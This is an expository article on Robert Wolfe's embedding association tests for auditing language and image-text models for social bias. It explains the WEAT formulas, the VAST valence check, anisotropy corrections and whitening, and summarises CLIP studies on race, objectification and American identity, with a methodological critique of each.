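# Robert Wolfe's embedding association methods for auditing foundation models

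## How an embedding association test works

An embedding association test is a statistical test of which concepts an AI model places close together. The model represents each word, sentence or picture as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar items get similar embeddings. The test compares two groups of items, such as flowers and insects, to measure whether one group is closer than the other to pleasant words relative to unpleasant ones. Researchers use it mainly to look for social stereotypes, with people's names or photographs as the items. Because the test works directly on embeddings, researchers don't have to prompt the model or judge what it writes.

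Robert Wolfe, an assistant professor at Rutgers University since 2025, adapted the test to language models and to models that handle images and text together. Wolfe (2025) lists the papers that describe these methods. VAST, which measures how well a language model's embeddings capture the pleasantness of words, began as Wolfe's master's thesis at George Washington University under Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist who co-invented the original test for word embeddings. Wolfe and Caliskan published VAST in 2022. They also applied the test to photographs in several papers from 2022 and 2023. Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who helped develop the corresponding test for people, co-wrote one of these, *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*. Wolfe developed ML-EAT, a 2024 version that reports the components behind the final score, with Alexis Hiniker and Bill Howe, who co-chaired Wolfe's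 doctoral committee at the University of Washington.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The simplest embeddings represent single words. A program such as GloVe (2014) counts how often words occur near each other in a very large body of text, then compresses the counts into one vector of about 300 numbers for each word. Two words that occur near the same other words end up with similar vectors, even if they rarely occur side by side.

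The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To compute the cosine of two vectors, one multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. It is hard to tell, though, whether a cosine of .31 between "rose" and "love" is high. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concede that such similarities "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation" in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the paper that introduced the association test. Their test therefore relies on differences between cosines.

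Another limitation of GloVe that matters for Wolfe's work is that it gives each word one vector for all its uses, so the name "Will" shares a vector with the verb at the start of a question. Later language models compute a contextualized embedding, a vector that depends on the sentence around the word. The formulas below apply to such vectors unchanged, but the researcher has to choose the sentence, and the choice can affect the score.

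### From reaction times to cosines

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures people's associations by timing them as they sort words as fast as possible using two response keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairing. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists take the time difference as a sign of how strongly people associate the concepts. Dividing the difference in average (log-transformed) times by their standard deviation gives an effect size, Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

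Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. A high cosine means that two words are close in the vector space, much as a short reaction time suggests that two concepts are close in a person's mind. They ran their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on GloVe vectors built from 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, which kept them from picking words that would give the answer they expected. They had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the text, and they removed the same number of European American names at random to keep the sets equal.

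The test reproduced the direction of all eight IAT findings they tried:

| Groups compared | Concepts | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
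| Math, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Agreement in direction across eight tests is good evidence that the vectors hold the associations, but the effect sizes can differ. The link between gender and career is the weakest of the eight in people and the strongest in GloVe, and Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing IAT and WEAT effect sizes number by number. An IAT effect size describes variation among people or trials, while the "subjects" in the WEAT are words. The vectors average over everyone who wrote the text, so the WEAT can't measure variation between writers.

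The 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words of the flower test recur throughout Wolfe's work. The pleasant words include "caress", "freedom", "love", "peace", "rainbow", "diploma" and "vacation". The unpleasant words include "abuse", "filth", "murder", "poison", "divorce", "jail" and "poverty". The unpleasant list has two variants, one with "agony" and "prison" and the other with "bomb" and "evil". The difference matters because "bomb" is also one of the 25 weapon words, and a word compared with itself has a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

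Several of these words have social meanings as well as pleasant or unpleasant ones. If a group's names lie near "jail" and "poverty", the test scores them as unpleasant, although the text used to train the vectors may have been about policing or income. The choice of word list also affects the result. For one set of names from a well-known study of hiring discrimination, Caliskan and colleagues obtained d = 1.50 with the 25-word lists and 1.28 with newer lists of eight words each. Both effects are large, so the conclusion holds in that case, but a result near 0.3 would be less secure.

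### The score, the effect size and the p-value

The procedure needs two target sets, X and Y (flowers and insects), and two attribute sets, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). For each target word w, the association score is its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the scores of the two target sets:

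d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

An invented example with two words in each target set shows the arithmetic. Suppose the first word in X has an average cosine of .30 with A and .22 with B, so its score is .08. The second word in X scores .06, and the two words in Y score .02 and .00. The average is .07 for X and .01 for Y, a difference of .06. Dividing this difference by the sample standard deviation of all four scores, about .0365, gives a d of about 1.64, which is about twice the conventional threshold for a large effect.

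Dividing every score by ten shrinks the difference to .006 and the standard deviation to about .0037, but d is still 1.64. The effect size therefore doesn't measure the absolute size of the associations. A model that barely distinguishes the two groups can get the same d as one that separates them widely, if the scores within each model are spread out in the same proportions. A positive d also doesn't mean that Y is more strongly associated with B than with A, since neither word in Y has a negative score in the example.

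The denominator pools X and Y, so a wide gap between the sets also raises the standard deviation, and d cannot go above 2. (With the sample standard deviation, the ceiling is slightly lower, at 1.73 for four words in total and 1.98 for fifty.) The usual Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no ceiling; on the invented scores it would be 4.24. The two versions hardly differ near the conventional thresholds, where a Cohen's d of 0.8 corresponds to about 0.74 in a WEAT. They differ sharply toward the top of the scale, where the gap between 1.5 and 1.8 in a WEAT corresponds to a much larger gap in Cohen's d.

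For the p-value, the test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y. A permutation test pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic each time:

p = share of splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

If the division into flowers and insects had nothing to do with pleasantness, random divisions would often produce a difference in pleasantness at least as large as the real division does. A small p means that few random divisions produce a difference that large.

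The original description is slightly inconsistent here. Its text describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets. The text also counts splits that give the observed difference "or greater", while the formula counts only greater ones. The treatment of ties hardly matters with long lists, but it does with short ones. Four words allow only 6 equal splits, and in the example no other split reaches the real split's difference of .12. The strict formula therefore gives p = 0, as if the result were certain. If the real split is counted, p is 1/6, or about .17, which is the lowest value four words can produce, however clean the separation. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits, so p can fall below .0001.

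Two sets of 25 allow about 126 trillion splits, too many to enumerate, so researchers draw a random sample. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), for instance, used 100,000 random splits and took as its p-value the share whose statistic exceeded the observed one. A small p-value supports only the claim that the labels X and Y matter for these words in this model. It does not show that another list of insects, or a second model trained on the same text, would give the same result.

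### Measuring one word at a time

Wolfe often needs a score for a single word or image and not for a group. The single-category version (SC-EAT, or SC-WEAT when all the items are words) supplies one by moving the standard deviation down a level:

d(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

The numerator is the association score from before, and the denominator is now the spread of the word's cosines with all the attribute words. The permutation test that Caliskan describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (2023) shuffles the attribute words between A and B, since there is only one target. Her example is "scientist", which leans toward male terms in GloVe with d = 0.80.

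The formula dates from the 2017 paper, which used it for a different purpose. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words for their closeness to female as against male terms, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the scores and the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. In at least one respect, this supports the method more strongly than the IAT comparisons do, because the scores for individual words track an outside quantity in size as well as direction. The result also complicates the word "bias", because a vector can reflect both a stereotype and an accurate employment statistic, and the score cannot separate them.

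### Images and captions in one space

This arithmetic also works on vectors that don't come from words, as long as everything being compared lies in the same vector space. Until 2021, that requirement was an obstacle to testing photographs against written descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP model removed the obstacle by representing images and text in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

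CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 image-caption pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption, over a billion combinations. Training then adjusts both parts to raise the cosines of the true pairs and lower those of the mismatched ones. No one supplies a fixed list of categories, so CLIP learns from whatever people tend to write next to a certain kind of picture, including stereotypes.

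The trained model can sort images into categories it never had as training labels, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes the candidate labels as short texts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP embeds the image and the texts, and the label with the highest cosine wins. To turn the cosines into probabilities, the model divides each one by a number called the temperature, τ, and applies the softmax function:

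probability of label i = exp(cosᵢ / τ) / sum of exp(cosⱼ / τ) over all labels j

Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, which amounts to multiplying each cosine by about 14, and let training adjust it, with the multiplier capped at 100. This scaling can turn a small gap between cosines into a confident-looking classification. If an image has cosines of .25 and .23 to two labels (invented numbers again), the probabilities are 50.5% and 49.5% with no multiplier, 57% and 43% at the starting temperature, and 88% and 12% at the cap.

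*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the cosine in a trained CLIP model as reflecting the probability that an image and a caption belong together. This is right only relative to the other captions the user supplies. The probabilities across those captions always add up to 100%, so CLIP still classifies a photograph of a horse as a dog or a cat if those are the only two choices.

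An association test on CLIP uses the cosines directly, with photographs as the targets and texts as the attributes, or the other way round. The temperature does not affect the result, because multiplying every cosine by 100 does not change the effect size d, just as dividing by ten did not change it in the example. Two models with the same effect size can therefore differ considerably in how strongly they favor one label over the others for a photograph.

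## Checking that a language model's embeddings carry meaning: the VAST test

A bias score is of little use unless the embeddings used to compute it reflect what words mean. If "murder" and "joy" lie equally close to the pleasant words in a model's vector space, a difference in pleasantness scores between two sets of names is probably an artifact of the space's geometry. One safeguard is to first score ordinary words whose pleasantness people agree on and compare the scores with human ratings.

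*ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney and Caliskan, 2021) introduced such a check for embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. ValNorm takes a list of words that people have rated for pleasantness, computes each word's single-category valence score, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the scores and the ratings. For a list of 399 English words, the correlation was .88 out of a possible 1.

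### How VAST works

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, extended the check to language models, where a word has many embeddings. Their main subject was the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that predicts the next word of a text. GPT-2 turns each word into 768 numbers (layer 0) and then updates them in 12 layers, each of which mixes in information from the preceding words. A word therefore has 13 embeddings in every sentence. The procedure has five steps:

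1. Choose a sentence context for the words.
2. Run every rated word, and the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, through the model in that context, and save the embedding from each layer.
3. Compute each rated word's SC-WEAT score, using attribute words from the same layer.
4. For each layer, correlate the scores with the human ratings.
5. Repeat with other contexts, and with other ways of representing words that the model splits into pieces.

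The ratings come from three lexicons. College students rated the 399 words of the Bellezza lexicon from 1 to 5, psychology students rated the 1,034 words of ANEW from 1 to 9, and online workers rated the 13,915 words of the Warriner lexicon. Most of Bellezza's words are very pleasant or very unpleasant, so a high correlation is easier to reach on Bellezza than on Warriner.

The four contexts separate the meaning of a word from the meaning of its sentence. In the random context, each word appears in a sentence from Reddit. The "bleached" context is "This is WORD", which adds almost no meaning. In the aligned context, the sentence matches the word's human rating. Words rated 7.5 or higher get "It is very pleasant to think of WORD", words rated below 2.5 get "It is very unpleasant to think of WORD", and words in the middle get "It is neither pleasant nor unpleasant to think of WORD". Ratings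 in between get the pleasant or unpleasant template without "very". The misaligned context swaps the pleasant and unpleasant templates, so "murder" appears in "It is very pleasant to think of murder", while neutral words keep their template.

Up to layer 8, the sentence hardly matters. At that layer the random, bleached and misaligned scores are within .01 of one another on all three lexicons, which suggests that the embeddings mainly represent the word itself. Above it the scores separate, as these correlations on the Bellezza lexicon show:

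| Context | Layer 11 | Layer 12 (top) | Layer 12 after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .72 | .17 | .58 |
| Bleached | .76 | .32 | .76 |
| Aligned | .77 | .42 | .85 |
| Misaligned | .55 | .14 | .54 |

By layer 11, a sentence that clashes with the word lowers the score to .55, compared with .76 for "This is WORD". An association test on the upper layers therefore partly measures the sentence the researcher chose. The pattern differs between models. In RoBERTa, which uses the words both before and after the target, scores for the different contexts diverge starting at the first layer.

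### Words that the model splits into pieces

GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary and splits words outside it into fragments. It keeps 8,421 of the Warriner words whole and splits 5,494. Wolfe and Caliskan compared the split words with an equally large random sample of whole ones. They dropped the attribute words that GPT-2 splits, which left 23 in each attribute set. Whole words scored .70 at layer 0, before the model had done any processing. Split words reached their best score, .46, only at layer 8. The last fragment represented a split word better than the average of its fragments did, presumably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the last fragment's embedding can draw on the whole word.

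Tests that use rare names can mislead. The original WEAT left out the rarest names, but a language model can assemble any name from fragments, so the test returns a number even when the name's embedding holds little information. If the model splits one group's names more often than the other's, the test compares well-formed embeddings with poor ones, and the difference can look like bias.

Wolfe and Caliskan had already studied names in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (2021), where they swapped names in otherwise identical human-written sentences. In four language models, embeddings for under-represented groups were more similar to one another but changed more across the layers. They concluded that the models generalize poorly to groups that rarely appear in training and overfit to contexts that are often stereotypical.

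Rare words are also the ones that get split, and the VAST experiment does not control for frequency, so it does not show whether rarity or splitting lowers the score. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between two names favored more popular and more stereotypically white names, while the number of fragments made no visible difference. This suggests that frequency is the more likely cause, but the result concerns the models' choices, not their embeddings, so a test on embeddings still needs to check how the model splits its names.

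### Anisotropy and its repair

The collapse in GPT-2's top layer has a different cause. The aligned score fell from .77 to .42, but it would have stayed high if the embeddings had merely absorbed the sentence, since the aligned sentences express the human rating in words. Wolfe and Caliskan traced the drop to anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into one direction. In the top layer, 8 of a vector's 768 numbers make up more than 80% of its length, and any two words have a cosine similarity above .99.

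Suppose, for example, that every vector has one very large number, 100, that has nothing to do with meaning, and many small ones with a combined length of 10 that carry the meaning. Two words with the same meaning then have a cosine of 1.00, and two with opposite meanings still have one of .98. Squeezing all cosines into a narrow range would leave the effect size d unchanged, but d can be distorted if the large number varies between words. If it is 100 for one word and 90 for another, unrelated word, their cosine drops by about .001, as much as if the cosine between their meaningful parts had fallen by .12. Association tests find few differences that large in GloVe.

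The repair comes from Mu and Viswanath (2018), who developed it for fixed word embeddings. One subtracts the average embedding μ from each vector, finds the directions along which the vectors vary most (the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on), and deletes each vector's share of the top k:

v′ = (v − μ) − sum of [(v − μ) · uᵢ] uᵢ for i = 1 to k

With k = 8, the bleached score in the top layer rises from .32 to .76. The misaligned score recovers only to .54, so the sentence still has an influence. At layer 8, where the embeddings were already good, removing two components gives .87 for the bleached context and .90 for the aligned one. Wolfe and Caliskan note that .90 beats ValNorm's .88 for fixed embeddings, but the aligned sentences already contain the rating. The bleached score of .87 is the fairer comparison, and it is about the same as ValNorm's.

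The deleted components are useful to GPT-2, though not for representing the current word. A simple classifier predicted whether the next word was a noun slightly better from the top 8 components of the current word's embedding (F1 score of .62) than from the rest of the vector (.59). This makes sense because GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, and by the last layer much of the vector is about what comes next.

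Removing the components also changes the bias results. Wolfe and Caliskan ran ten standard WEAT tests on GPT-2's top layer, and 8 of the 10 results moved toward the human stereotype after the components were removed. They conclude that these components had been masking social biases, but they also report that some effects, especially for names, vary with the number removed. There is no firm rule for choosing that number. Mu and Viswanath suggest about one per hundred dimensions, or roughly eight for GPT-2. In XLNet, another language model, removing a single component raised the top-layer score from .56 to .74, and removing five added only .02. A racial bias score that depends on this choice is weak evidence unless the researcher reports it for several different numbers of removed components.

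### Models that need less repair

Anisotropy differs widely between models, even within one family. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) compared the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with the largest, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), using ML-EAT, a test that also reports the raw cosines. They took embeddings from the top layer, using the "This is" sentence, and did not correct for anisotropy. In the small model, the average cosines between target and attribute groups lie between .97 and .99. Six of its ten effect sizes are negative, and the only significant one, for mental and physical disease, is −1.20, which runs against the stereotype. In the XL model, the cosines range from .18 to .49, all ten effects are positive, and eight are significant. Someone who tested only the small model might have reported that GPT-2 had few human-like biases.

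The training objective also matters. CLIP's text encoder has the same architecture as GPT-2, but it is trained to match captions to images rather than to predict words. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) reports an average cosine similarity of .24 between word embeddings in CLIP's top layer, compared with .96 in GPT-2's. A vector's five largest values make up 39% of its length in CLIP and over 97% in GPT-2. CLIP's best ValNorm score was .88 and GPT-2's was .76. Without a marker for the beginning of the text, GPT-2's score in the same layer fell to .59.

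Wolfe and Caliskan could not tell whether the images or the contrastive training (training on matched and mismatched pairs) caused the difference. Later measurements on text-only models suggest that contrastive training accounts for at least part of it. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, report an average cosine of .95 for RoBERTa and .48 for a version with added contrastive training on text alone.

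### Learning a valence direction

Deleting components discards information, even if most of it concerns grammar. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, left the embeddings alone and replaced the cosine. They trained a linear classifier to separate the 25 pleasant from the 25 unpleasant words with the widest possible gap. The direction u perpendicular to the boundary serves as a valence scale, and a word's score is its projection onto that scale:

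S(v, u) = (v · u) / (u · u)

A classifier can nearly always separate just 50 words in hundreds of dimensions, so the separation alone is not evidence that the embeddings carry meaning. The evidence is that the scale also works for the Bellezza words. Using projections instead of cosines raised the correlation with human ratings from .56 to .81 in the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. The correlation rose from .39 to .74 in XLNet, but only from .33 to .48 in RoBERTa. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar projection that correlates at .71 with human valence ratings for 44,728 words.

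For the bias test, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 4,096 phrases that each describe a "person" with one word from each of 12 pairs, such as young or old, affluent or destitute, and male or female. They then measured how far each word shifted the embedding of "person" along the valence scale. In all five models, "heterosexual" made the embedding more pleasant than "homosexual" did, and "cisgender" made it more pleasant than "transgender" did. Other effects changed direction between models. "Young" was more pleasant than "old" in GPT-Neo (d = 0.50) but less pleasant in ALBERT (−0.68), and "male" was more pleasant than "female" in ALBERT (0.27) but less pleasant in T5 (−0.93). Many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰, but they are weak evidence about ordinary sentences because all the phrases share one unnatural template with a fixed word order.

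### Whitening

Ono and colleagues keep the cosine and rescale the whole space. Their method, ZCA whitening, estimates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of a model's embeddings from up to 100,000 samples, then transforms each vector:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

ZCA whitening shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, until the variance is about equal in all of them. It moves the vectors less than any other transformation that achieves this. The researcher doesn't have to choose how many components to delete, but still has to choose a sample of text and a small constant that stabilizes the calculation. In GPT-2, whitening lowered the average cosine from .997 to .001 and raised the correlation between cosines and human ratings of word relatedness from .26 to .62.

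They ran ten WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it, so 31% changed status. A selection of the effect sizes (an asterisk marks p < .05):

| Groups compared | GloVe | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.17* → 1.18* | 0.25 → 1.13* | 0.69* → 1.10* |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.30* → 1.16* | −0.87 → 1.05* | 0.34 → 1.11* |
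| European, African American names (32 each) | 0.95* → 0.24 | 1.24* → 0.57* | 0.55* → −0.30 |
| European, African American names (16 each) | 1.32* → 0.81* | 0.94* → −0.33 | 1.19* → 0.31 |
| Math, arts | 1.28* → 1.27* | −0.58 → 0.69 | 1.54* → 1.51* |
| Mental, physical disease | −− | −0.01 → 1.55* | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Young, old people's names | 0.75 → 0.39 | 1.25* → 1.15* | 1.45* → 1.00* |

GloVe's results kept the same significance status on nine of the ten tests, including the disease comparison missing from the table (1.30 before whitening, 1.08 after, both significant). Earlier scores from GPT-2 and BERT look much less reliable, with some associations understated and others overstated. Whitening brings out the associations of flowers and weapons that any sound embedding should have, so their absence from the raw scores was probably an artifact. Most racial effects shrink, and 8 of the 12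 results that lost significance compare European American and African American names. Counting only changes in significance understates the instability, because GPT-2's math and arts result changes sign without being significant either time. The GloVe column does not overturn the 2017 findings, because Ono and colleagues used a smaller GloVe model trained on much less text.

Whitening may also distort the scores. In the contrastive version of RoBERTa, it cut the effect for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. If the absence of this association in raw GPT-2 shows distortion, its disappearance after whitening suggests distortion too. Anisotropy also doesn't predict well which results will change. RoBERTa had an average cosine of .95 but changed status on only one test.

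The choice of sentences may matter as much as the repair. Wolfe's team and Ono's team both tested the top layer of the small GPT-2 on young and old people's names. Without the repair, the effect was −0.44 with "This is" and 1.25 with embeddings averaged over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences.

### Agreement with ratings and the validity of a bias score

Poor agreement with valence ratings is a good reason to distrust a bias score, and checking for it still reveals failures in newer methods. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes another measure of associations in language models, reports correlations of .79 and .85 with the Bellezza ratings for two prompt templates. Without the measure's normalization step, the correlations are −.37 and .02.

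Good agreement with human ratings of pleasantness gives only limited support to a bias score from the same embeddings. People broadly agree that "vomit" is unpleasant, and Toney and Caliskan found that such associations were stable across seven languages and 200 years of English text. Gender stereotypes measured in the same embeddings varied between languages. The ratings can therefore be used to check a model's scores for ordinary words, but not for social groups. A model can also get ordinary words right while its embeddings of rare names are poor.

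Removing components from GPT-2's embeddings and whitening them both improve agreement with human judgments of words, but the two repairs can move racial bias scores in opposite directions. After Wolfe and Caliskan removed components, eight of the ten bias tests moved toward the stereotype, so at least one of the three racial tests did. After whitening, all three moved away from it. The studies used different sentences, which may explain part of the conflict, but agreement on ordinary words is not enough to decide which racial score to believe.

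Ono and colleagues did not compare their whitened scores with implicit bias in people or with the models' behavior. They recommend reporting raw and whitened scores side by side, which would at least show which results depend on whitening. Validating a score for a social group requires outside evidence about that group, such as the employment figures that Caliskan and colleagues used for occupations in 2017.

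## Testing image-and-text models with standardized photographs

Photographs avoid some of the problems with names, since a portrait is plainly a picture of a person. Wolfe's tests on CLIP usually use photographs of people from two groups as targets and short texts as attributes, though some tests compare one phrase with two sets of photographs.

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, checked the single-category test (SC-EAT) on OASIS, a set of 900 images that people have rated for pleasantness. They scored each image against the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and found that the scores correlated with the ratings at .77, somewhat below ValNorm's .88 for words. OASIS images range from war and sickness to nature and family, so the result shows that CLIP orders very different scenes by pleasantness much as people do. Neutral portraits differ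 far less from one another, so differences in their scores may still mainly reflect lighting or clothing.

### The Chicago Face Database

Standardized photographs hold details such as facial expression constant. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photo collection in which younger people smile more. If a model associates smiling with warmth, it will seem to favor the young, even if age itself has no effect.

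Two of Wolfe's studies use the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists built for research on race. It contains portraits of 597 people recruited in the United States, who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino/a or White. They all face the camera in the same grey T-shirt against a white background, and each face fills the same part of the picture. Wolfe's team used only the neutral expressions. The self-reported race labels are more reliable than those in many web-scraped datasets, where online workers guess each person's race, but they describe identity, not ancestry. According to Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, the project recruited only people who identified with a single race, and their family backgrounds are unknown.

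### The same women in different clothing

Wolfe and colleagues used more tightly controlled photographs in their 2023 study of sexual objectification, which means treating a person as a body and disregarding human characteristics such as emotions. The photographs came from SOBEM, a database with 28 photographs of each of 10 women. Each woman poses with a neutral expression and with anger, sadness and happiness at high and low intensity. She wears either a black shirt or a black bra, with her hair tied back or loose. The database therefore has 20 clothed and 20 partly clothed photographs of the same women for each emotion and intensity.

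The texts are matched as closely as the photographs. One set contains six terms such as "person", "woman" and "adult", and the other contains the same terms with an emotion word added, such as "angry person". Each term appears in five formats, from the bare phrase to "a photo of a [term]", which makes 30 texts per set. A positive effect size means that adding the emotion word favors the clothed photographs. The results for anger and happiness were as follows (an asterisk marks p < .05; ViT and RN are two types of image encoder):

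| Model | Anger, high | Anger, low | Happiness, high | Happiness, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 1.09* | 1.12* | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| CLIP ViT-B16 | 1.26* | 1.09* | 0.68* | 0.44 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 0.26 | 0.20 | −1.08* | −0.43 |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.70* | 0.49 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| CLIP RN101 | 1.11* | 0.78* | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.84* | 0.23 | 0.06 |
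| CLIP RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.82* | −0.13 | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B32 | 1.37* | 1.24* | 1.26* | 0.82* |

The anger effect is positive in all nine models, and in five it is large and significant at both intensities. Sadness gives significant positive effects in five models at each intensity. Happiness mostly gives no effect. In ViT-L14, however, where the anger effect is close to zero, the strong expression of happiness gives a large negative effect.

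The happiness results are a problem for the study's interpretation. If the models associated emotion in general less with partly clothed women, happiness should show the same effect. After seeing the results, Wolfe and colleagues suggested that happy faces are so common online that happiness is CLIP's default, or that "happy" describes the viewer of the picture. A simpler explanation is that captions rarely describe women in underwear as angry or sad, so the clothing lowers the similarity to "angry woman" whatever the face shows. SOBEM's neutral photographs could test this. If the models still associated "angry" more with the clothed photographs, and just as strongly, when the faces were neutral, the effect would not depend on recognizing anger. The published tests cover only anger, sadness and happiness.

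Wolfe and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image most affected its similarity to the emotion text. On average, only the face mattered in the clothed photographs, while the face and chest mattered in the others. This result confirms that clothing influences the score but fits either explanation.

The effect size formula ignores the fact that the photographs are paired by woman. Differences between the women widen the spread of scores, which can make d smaller. The standard permutation test treats 40 photographs of 10 women as 40 separate items, which can make p too small. A stricter test would swap each woman's clothing labels as a set. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, so the lowest possible p would be about .001, which is low enough to detect a consistent effect. Even this test would cover only 10 women, all White, and no comparable database of men exists.

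A second test in the same study had much less control over the images. Wolfe and colleagues took 20 Google image results for each of "female scientist", "male scientist" and the equivalent searches for doctors and CEOs. They excluded sexually suggestive pictures, famous people and pictures of more than one person. One text set described a sexual or romantic partner, and the other listed professional titles. Images of women were closer than images of men to the partner descriptions, relative to the titles, in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The photographs of women and men may differ in expression, clothing and background, and Google's ranking may favor stereotypical pictures. The test would also give a positive result if a model associated women less with "chief executive officer" but had no sexual association.

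### "We", "they" and American identity

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) adapted a psychological study of whether people implicitly equate being American with being White. They tested CLIP and two similar models, SLIP and BLIP. SLIP adds training on altered views of the same image, and BLIP can also generate text. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database. The attribute sets were eight "we" words, including "our", "us", "familiar" and "here", and eight "they" words, including "their", "them", "other" and "there".

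The database has different numbers of people in each group, while the original test needs equal sets. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore divided the difference between the group averages by a pooled standard deviation:

σₚ = √{[(N₁ − 1)s₁² + (N₂ − 1)s₂²] / (N₁ + N₂ − 2)}

Here N₁ and N₂ are the group sizes, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within each group. Defined this way, d is an ordinary Cohen's d and can exceed 2, so its large values are not comparable with those of the original test. The p-value came from Welch's t-test, which allows unequal group sizes and variances.

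A positive value means that White faces are closer to the "we" words:

| Model | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | .51 | .34 | .65 |
| CLIP | .46 | −.01 | .45 |
| SLIP | .64 | .49 | −.49 |

All values except −.01 are significant. Only the comparison with Asian faces is consistent across the three models. CLIP shows no difference between White and Black faces, and SLIP places Latina/o faces closer to "we" than White faces. A different set of eight "we" and "they" words might give a different result.

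It is also unclear what the test measures, since neither word list mentions America. In the original study, people found it easier to pair "we" words with faces from their own ethnic group. A model has no ethnic group, so its score more plausibly reflects which groups appear in the pictures people caption with "we" and "us".

Three single-category tests address the subject more directly by comparing one phrase with two sets of faces. "A photo of someone who is patriotic" was closer to White faces in all nine comparisons, eight of them significant. "A photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" was much closer to Asian and Latina/o faces in every model (d from −1.03 to −1.71). For Black faces, d ranged from −1.50 in BLIP to a nonsignificant .12 in SLIP. These results are stronger evidence than the pronoun test that the models treat Asian and Latina/o people as foreign, although each rests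 on a single phrase.

The third phrase describes someone "who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally". In BLIP, it was far closer to Black faces than to White faces, with a d of −3.10, which is outside the range of the original formula. Wolfe and Caliskan connect this with the finding that people see White Americans as less egalitarian. But the word "races" may also explain the result, because captions may mention race more often when the person pictured is not White. In SLIP, the phrase was closer to White faces (d = 1.05).

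### Matching faces to US states

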